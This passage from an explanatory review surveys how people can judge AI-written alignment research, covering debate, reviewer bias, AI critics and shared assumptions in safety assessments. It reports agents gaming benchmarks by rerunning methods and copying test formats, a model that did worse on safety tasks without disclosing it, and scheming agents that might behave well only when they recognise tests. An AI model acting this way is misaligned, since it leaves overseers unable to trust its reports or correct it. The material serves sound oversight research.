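Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss each debate in groups after reading it. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion also did not clearly raise agreement among *TASTE*'s raters or accuracy among the repliCATS forecasters.

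Combining the judges' separate answers worked slightly better. Simple voting was right 62.5% of the time and confidence-weighted voting 65.3%, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. Voting can't help much when judges are only slightly better than chance. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right only 66% of the time.

Experiments with AI judges suggest why discussion can fail. In groups of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. Groups told to reach a consensus became less accurate. In groups of different models, a lone judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. An evaluator who wants judges to discuss their answers should therefore choose different kinds of judges and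 record each judge's answer before the discussion.

### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

All these debates were short. Carro's debaters wrote at most 300 words each, and a typical debate between Michael's human debaters lasted fewer than three rounds. In a long argument, a dishonest debater might win without saying anything the opponent can show to be false. AISI describes OpenAI experiments, reported by Barnes and Christiano in 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

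Barnes and Christiano proposed addressing ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust the meaning of its words to fit later arguments. Human debaters can't be copied, which makes this difficult to test with people.

Hidden flaws are a harder problem. Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, but nobody, including the debater, knows which. The opponent knows that the claim is false but has to guess which step to attack, and will probably pick a sound one. The opponent can truthfully tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two debates apart. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody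 can fault, they will accept false claims, but distrusting long arguments would mean rejecting true claims that need them.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
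4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover must find a step whose 99% estimate is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, any step it picks has a 99% chance of being right, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing by challenging the estimate.

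An honest prover can have difficulty if its argument is fragile. If each of the 100 steps really deserves 99.9%, the argument has a 90% chance of being right, but an estimator who gives each step 99% would put that chance at 37%. A judge can hardly tell whether a step deserves 99% or 99.9%. The method therefore assumes stability, which means that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities change slightly. A case for an AI system's safety that needs 100 separate conditions to hold would not be stable. AISI lists testing the method with human participants as an open problem.

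### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Judges who know that an AI system is usually right may stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A reviewer can show both by believing an AI system's conclusion and then looking for evidence to support it.

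*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who knew that the AI was usually but not always correct. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In both experiments, the AI alone answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions alone and then again after chatting with an AI model. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat. People were right 55% of the time on their own. After the chat, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. Neither group beat the AI. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but they helped on the questions that the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result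 would be valuable if it replicates, because evaluators need human judges for the questions that the AI gets wrong.

The second experiment allowed much more checking. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Overall, participants were slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every AI answer.

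After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Many seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

It is reasonable for people to become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for evidence against it and finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who finds nothing against the answer should think it 81% likely to be right. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because research exposes some of them. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, even among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

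The research questions may have failed because they were poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A model that has missed a mistake may also fail to produce the question that would reveal it, so the questions should come from a different model or a person.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but its accuracy suggests that judges would do better to spend the same 20 minutes answering the question themselves and then compare their answer with the AI's. When there are only two possible answers, a person who is right where the AI is wrong must disagree with it. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, disagreement would flag 73% of the AI's wrong answers. The real share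 would be lower, since some questions are hard for everyone. In research, a judge could apply this method by analysing the data or predicting the result before reading the agent's conclusion.

In an earlier, more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who simply chatted with an AI assistant outperformed both unassisted people and the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people answered correctly more often when conversations were shorter. This may be partly because hard questions need longer conversations, but it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and trust the AI when they don't. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which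 people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

### AI critics of whole papers

An AI critic can avoid part of this problem, because it gives the judge specific objections to check instead of a conclusion to believe. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared such critics with the official reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column shows the share of criticisms that got the best rating on all three.

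| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Best rating on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more significant. The difference in significance may be partly due to the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms. The average human review contained nearly nine, and including minor problems such as typos lowers a reviewer's average. The comparison of correctness, however, is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers, because the scientists chose the top-rated human after reading the reviews.

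Even if 86% of criticisms are correct, a review with five of them will contain at least one wrong one about half the time, assuming the errors are independent. The judge then has to work out which one is wrong, and automation bias makes the judge less likely to do so. The scientists identified several common causes of wrong criticisms, including poor knowledge of a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over many files. A judge could check for the second by looking at whether the paper or its supplement already answers the objection.

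AI critics also found problems that people had missed. About a quarter of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. But two AI critics made the same point far more often than two human reviewers did (21% of pairs of criticisms, compared with 3%). So a panel of one AI critic and two people is probably better than a panel of three AI critics.

Kim and colleagues measured how good the criticisms were. They did not measure how many of each paper's flaws the reviewers found, because nobody had a complete list of those flaws. They also did not test whether reading the AI reviews helped anyone reach a better verdict. The models they tested are about a year old, so newer ones may do better, particularly on correctness.

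### AI feedback to reviewers

AI can also comment on a person's review instead of writing its own. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for AI feedback. The tool pointed out vague comments, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but was designed not to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers received the feedback only after submitting a complete review, so the AI could not influence their first impression of the submission. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) also describes this feature.

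Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The reviews may really have improved, but the added length may also have influenced these judgments, since Goldberg's padded reviews got higher ratings without containing anything new.

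The feedback could plausibly make reviews more accurate, because it sent reviewers back to passages they had overlooked. But revision rates, length and clarity don't measure the accuracy of reviews or whether reviewers became better at telling sound papers from flawed ones.

### From short questions to whole papers

The aids with the clearest ground truth are mostly the ones furthest from real reviewing.

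| Aid | What people judged | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Questions about stories, short factual claims | Whether the judge chose the right answer |
| Voting after a debate | Short factual claims | Whether the group chose the right answer |
| Arguments for both answers, AI research questions | Two-option questions | Whether the judge chose the right answer |
| Discussion | Short factual claims, and whole papers in repliCATS | Right answers, and forecasts of replications |
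| AI critics | Whole papers with code | Experts' ratings of each criticism |
| AI feedback on reviews | Reviews of whole papers | Revisions, length and clarity |

Experimenters have tested discussion on whole papers with an independent ground truth, and it did not clearly help. Nobody seems to have tested whether debate or an AI critic helps people correctly judge a whole paper with a known flaw.

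Debate may work differently on papers. In the experiments, judges knew that exactly one of two answers was right, and each debater defended one. In a debate about whether a paper is sound, the critic can attack any detail, while the defender has to answer every attack. Almost every real paper has some weakness, so even a dishonest critic of a sound paper will have true criticisms to make. The judge then has to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to change the conclusion, and experts often disagree about that. In Kim's study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. A debate about one specific claim, such as whether test data leaked into the training set, would be much closer to the conditions under which debate has worked.

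## Setting up the evaluation of AI-written alignment research

Alignment researchers disagree about whether people can judge AI-written alignment research well enough to rely on it. They disagree partly about how hard judging is in general, and partly about how much of the research will be impossible to test. An evaluator can start work without settling the dispute, but it helps to know which claims the dispute affects, because different kinds of claim need different checks.

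### Is judging research easier than producing it?

The best-known argument that it is comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. In most fields, people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. When people can't find the flaws in a piece of work, an AI critic can point them out, and people can then confirm that the flaws are real.
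4. People can therefore get good alignment research from AI systems by keeping the work that survives such criticism.

Leike supports the general claim by pointing out that people can choose between smartphones without being able to build one, and that sports fans can tell who is winning. He accepts that there are exceptions, for example in cryptography.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the exceptions are the usual case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects close study of almost any object in his house to reveal faults he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle, and when his neck hurts later, he has to investigate to find out why. Buyers who don't know what to check can't reward a manufacturer for getting it right, so the manufacturer has little reason to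 try. Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way.

One of his examples is a research paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right. When Luo and colleagues' AI auditor likewise had only a paper to work from, it did no better than chance.

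Commenters on Wentworth's post replied that judging a refrigerator can be easier than building one without being easy, since someone who misses its faults would do even worse at building one. They are right, but Leike's plan needs judges who are accurate enough for the decision at hand, and people can judge work badly even when judging it is much easier than doing it. Reviewing a report of a medical trial for two hours is far easier than running the trial, yet the BMJ's reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors.

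Another commenter objected that Wentworth had shown only that some properties are hard to check, not that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that one such property is enough if safety depends on it, and suggested strategic deception as a candidate. The commenter replied that deception takes many forms and that developers can check for some of them, but agreed that with today's understanding these checks would probably not be enough for a very powerful system.

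Leike defends the claim about alignment research by arguing that if it were false, people with good ideas about alignment could not convince anyone else, and everyone would have to arrive at the same ideas independently. This is a good argument about human research, but it may not apply to AI authors. People who accept a colleague's argument rely partly on knowing that the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI system.

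Leike acknowledges that he doesn't know how to tell which tasks an AI critic can be trusted on. In 2022, a commenter on his proposal from that year, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected to the last step of his argument. If developers select research that looks promising to reviewers, they also select whatever fools reviewers. Leike considers this one of the core difficulties, and Wen and colleagues later measured it in people judging answers and programs.

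### Experiments, formal methods and conceptual work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that how well judges can distinguish correct research from persuasive research depends on what they can consult besides their own opinion. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes research that experiments can test, research that formal methods such as mathematical proof can check, and conceptual research, for which neither is available.

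Most empirical alignment research belongs to the first group. Carlsmith expects it to be about as hard to judge as biology or physics, where experts have a good record of eventually agreeing. It should be easier in one respect, because alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat an experiment on it at computer speed, while neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. The easiest work to judge aims only to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests.

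Conceptual alignment research includes descriptions of how an AI system might become dangerous, criticism of methods that nobody can test yet, and overall safety strategies. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and must judge it before the answer is known. Carlsmith says philosophy and futurism work this way, and thinks their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

Carlsmith categorizes claims by how people can check them, not by how much thought went into them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A claim can also move between categories. Some ideas about deceptive AI were pure speculation until models became capable enough for experiments.

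Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be weak evidence from someone who could easily invent one. When judges can't check a study directly, they need evidence about the agent that produced it, such as how that agent behaves on slightly easier problems whose answers the judges know.

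He proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to get better at judging conceptual research. For example, agents could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of help let people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI researcher as good as the best human ones mainly through empirical work. But he accepts that the case for trusting such a system would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experiments into one estimate of the risk.

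### The argument that wrong safety assessments could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with that combined estimate, which they call an overall safety assessment. It gives the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. They use Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, and fuzzy tasks, which don't, so reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Their paper is about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

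A safety assessment involves at least two fuzzy decisions. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because they can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They must decide how much they can infer about the real danger from the results, and how to combine results whose uncertainties are connected. Even work that looks well defined involves smaller fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

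Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes in AI-written work to be harder to find, apart from the optimisation pressure already discussed:

- Agents make unfamiliar errors. A model can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test written by an agent might reveal its purpose to the model being tested in a way that no human reviewer would think to check.
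- Agents produce more research. This means more errors in total, and reviewers who have to hurry.
- Agents may use arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments depend on new concepts or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read.
- Copies of one model share training and are likely to share mistakes, so their studies provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies by different people.

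Agents may eventually design the measures of success as well. A flaw in a measure would then affect every later study that tried to improve results on it.

Developers can't safely wait for later work to reveal these mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but that belief put nobody in danger before later work corrected it.

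Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents that perform fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, and see two possible ways to get them. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has without judging the hard task itself. Or they could divide a hard task into parts that people can judge. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods such as debate don't provide a way to combine connected probabilities.

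### Ten studies that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming and all depend on the same assumption. To see how much this matters, suppose that each paper reports a different test of the agent, and that an agent that isn't scheming passes each test 90% of the time. A scheming agent passes 30% of the time if it can't tell that it is being tested, and 90% of the time if it can, because it then behaves well. All ten papers rely on the assumption that it can't tell.

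Suppose the evaluator initially thinks scheming is 50% likely, and then the agent passes every test. The table shows how likely scheming still is if the assumption is certainly true, and if there is a 10% chance that it is false for all the tests at once.

| Tests passed | Assumption certain | Assumption 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
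| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

An evaluator who treats the ten studies as independent will put the risk at about one in 59,000, when it is one in 11. The mistake is in how the evaluator combined the studies, so reviewers could check each study's code, rerun its analyses and replicate its results without finding anything wrong.

Ninety more studies of the same kind would not help. One equally informative study that didn't depend on the assumption would lower the risk from 9.1% to 3.2%. Testing the assumption and becoming 99% confident in it would lower the risk to 1%. When an agent can produce studies easily, an evaluator should therefore check what assumptions the existing ones share before requesting more.

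Real assumptions are harder to deal with, because nobody knows a figure like the 90% for them and some shared assumptions go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be connected even when no two of them are, and that the connections can change suddenly if the next agent learns a new way to cheat. An agent could pick a few key papers to simplify the combination, but the evaluator would then have to trust the agent's choice.

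### Replies to the argument

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but he doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for progress on them. He argues that developers only need to build an AI researcher about as good as human researchers, and it could then work on aligning more powerful systems. People can read and understand research at that level, since it is their own field. Progress in many areas can also be measured, for example by having an AI auditor try to provoke bad behaviour. Decisions that depend on research taste take up little of his team's time, and agents with poor taste could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results repeatedly.

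Repeated replication would remove many chance findings but would not reveal a shared assumption like the one in the ten studies, because every replication would also make it. In a comment on Leike's essay, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. He also doubts that people can find the fuzzy decisions and check only those, because such decisions occur throughout the work, including even what an agent chooses to plot.

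Some readers of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expect instead that people who know AI-written studies often contain hidden flaws will give each study less weight, so the main harm will be wasted effort rather than false confidence. Giving each study less weight would help with flaws in separate studies, but it corrects poorly for an assumption the studies share. Suppose the evaluator in the example treats each pass as only 1.5 times as likely from an honest agent as from a scheming one, instead of three times. After ten passes, the evaluator will still put the risk at 1.7%, less than a fifth of the true figure. Treating all ten studies as a single one, with the original ratio of three, would give 25%, which is too high.

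### What happens when agents do the research

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 had the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, do very different kinds of research. Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed training methods for a small open model and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers hid the test questions and the existence of a further benchmark from the agents.

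The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to audits in which another AI model invented new scenarios. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

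Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly due to luck. The experiment is better evidence that agents can find useful methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

The benchmarks are also only substitutes for how a deployed model would behave, and the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment did not cover failures that have no benchmark. The agents, the auditor and the audit's judge were all Claude models, which may share blind spots. The check for side effects could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so the trained models passed even though they got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five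 of them.

The other experiment gave an agent research questions to answer instead of a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

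The agents did all the engineering without help, but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budget for model use. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Both developers have since released stronger models, so the result may be out of date.

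The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work better than most referees. They also knew that an AI system had written it, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers too weak for either factor to have changed the verdicts. The papers' weakness also made them easier to judge, so the experiment can't show whether the same experts would notice one subtle error in an otherwise good paper.

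The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the results support Leike. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so recognising the weaknesses was evidently easier than fixing them.

An evaluator also can't assume that an agent did its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that seem to barely try on conceptual tasks that are very hard to check. A poor result from an agent may therefore be only weak evidence that the idea was bad.

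### Evaluating one claim from start to finish

Suppose an agent reports that its training method reduces deception. The model lied in 40% of test conversations before training and 20% afterwards. The evaluator uses Chen and colleagues' definition of deception, which is stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false. The checks below start with those that take the least work, so that the evaluator can stop early if the claim fails.

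Before the agent runs the final experiment, the evaluator writes down the exact claim and how to test it. The plan specifies the models, the questions, the number of training runs and the smallest reduction that would count as success. The evaluator also sets limits on side effects. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never lies, so the evaluator has to count how many questions the model still answers. If the evaluator wants to measure a change in general ability to within three percentage points, and accuracy is around 70%, each version of the model must answer about 1,800 questions instead of the 200 or 300 that Chen and colleagues used. The claim fails at this stage if nobody can describe a result that would contradict it, or if the finished paper uses a different measure from the plan.

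Next, the evaluator checks the artifacts for test questions in the training data, unreported runs and differences between the code and the paper. Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it had copied a benchmark's format into the training data. If the evaluator finds either problem, the reported 20% can't be trusted, although the method might still work.

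The evaluator then reruns the whole procedure, training the model again from several random starting points. The agent may have saved the luckiest of many models, and testing that model again wouldn't reveal this. If five new models lie in 33% of conversations on average, most of the reported improvement was luck. If two of the five lie as often as before, the method is unreliable even if the average looks good.

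The next tests should use new cases, such as unfamiliar questions, long conversations and larger models. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve their score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. An evaluator should also save one test for the end and base no earlier decisions on it. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they treated the audits, which they had not used for any choice, as the real test of those methods. The claim fails if the model stops lying only in the format it was trained on, or replaces its lies with true statements chosen to mislead.

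The evaluator also plants known errors, first to test the tool that counts lies. Suppose the model lies in 44% of conversations both before and after training. If the tool catches 90% of the lies before training but only 45% afterwards, because the model has learned to lie more vaguely, the measured rate will fall from about 40% to 20% even though the model is no more honest. To test for this, the evaluator can edit some of the trained model's answers to include statements that the model contradicts when nobody is pressuring it. If the tool misses many more of these than it misses in answers written in the original model's style, the result is unreliable.

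The human reviewers need a similar test. Leike proposes a randomised trial in which people see either a real piece of work or a copy with a subtle flaw, with or without an AI assistant. He describes one such experiment, in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. Here, the flawed copies of the study might include one in which test data leaked into training. If reviewers approve the flawed copies as often as the original, their approval is no evidence that the original is sound. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might notice an alteration to the text without understanding the flaw, so some copies should contain harmless changes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors throughout a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

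Some questions will take too many resources to test on every method, such as whether the model stays honest after months of further training. The evaluator can first score several people's forecasts of less demanding tests, then ask each person separately to forecast the answer to one of these questions. An average forecast of a 30% chance that the model stays honest would be a good reason not to rely on the method until someone runs the experiment.

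Finally, experts have to judge whether the result matters. Fewer lies in tests might mean that the model has become more honest, or that it has learned to recognise tests. The experts should separately write down which explanation they favour and what evidence would change their minds, because the researchers in *TASTE* agreed only about half the time on which proposals were better. They should also list the assumptions that this study shares with the other safety evidence. The claim fails at this step if the experts can't explain why the tested lies resemble the deception that developers fear. If the experts disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement instead of an average, and should not count the study as evidence that the model is safe to deploy.

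Other claims need a different selection of checks.

| Kind of claim | Example | Most useful evaluations | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score improved | A training method halves lying on a benchmark | Fixed plan, complete logs, retraining, hidden tests | Whether the benchmark measures what matters |
| An experiment revealed a pattern | Models deceive more when they expect to be replaced | Artifact checks, reanalysis, replication on other models | Whether more capable models behave the same way |
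| A theorem is true | Any system that meets three conditions avoids certain actions | Computer-checked proof, independent translation of the formal statement | Whether a real system meets the conditions |
| A search found no problem | An audit found no scheming | Planted problems of varied difficulty | Problems of a kind that nobody planted |
| A project is worth funding | A proposal for a new way to monitor agents | Small trials, recorded forecasts, some projects funded at random | The value of ideas that take years to test |
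| A conceptual argument is sound | A description of how training could produce scheming | Separate written objections from experts who disagree, planted mistakes in similar arguments | Whether the conclusion is true |
| A system is safe to deploy | Ten favourable studies combined into one estimate | A list of shared assumptions, tests of those assumptions, evidence that doesn't depend on them | Assumptions that nobody noticed |
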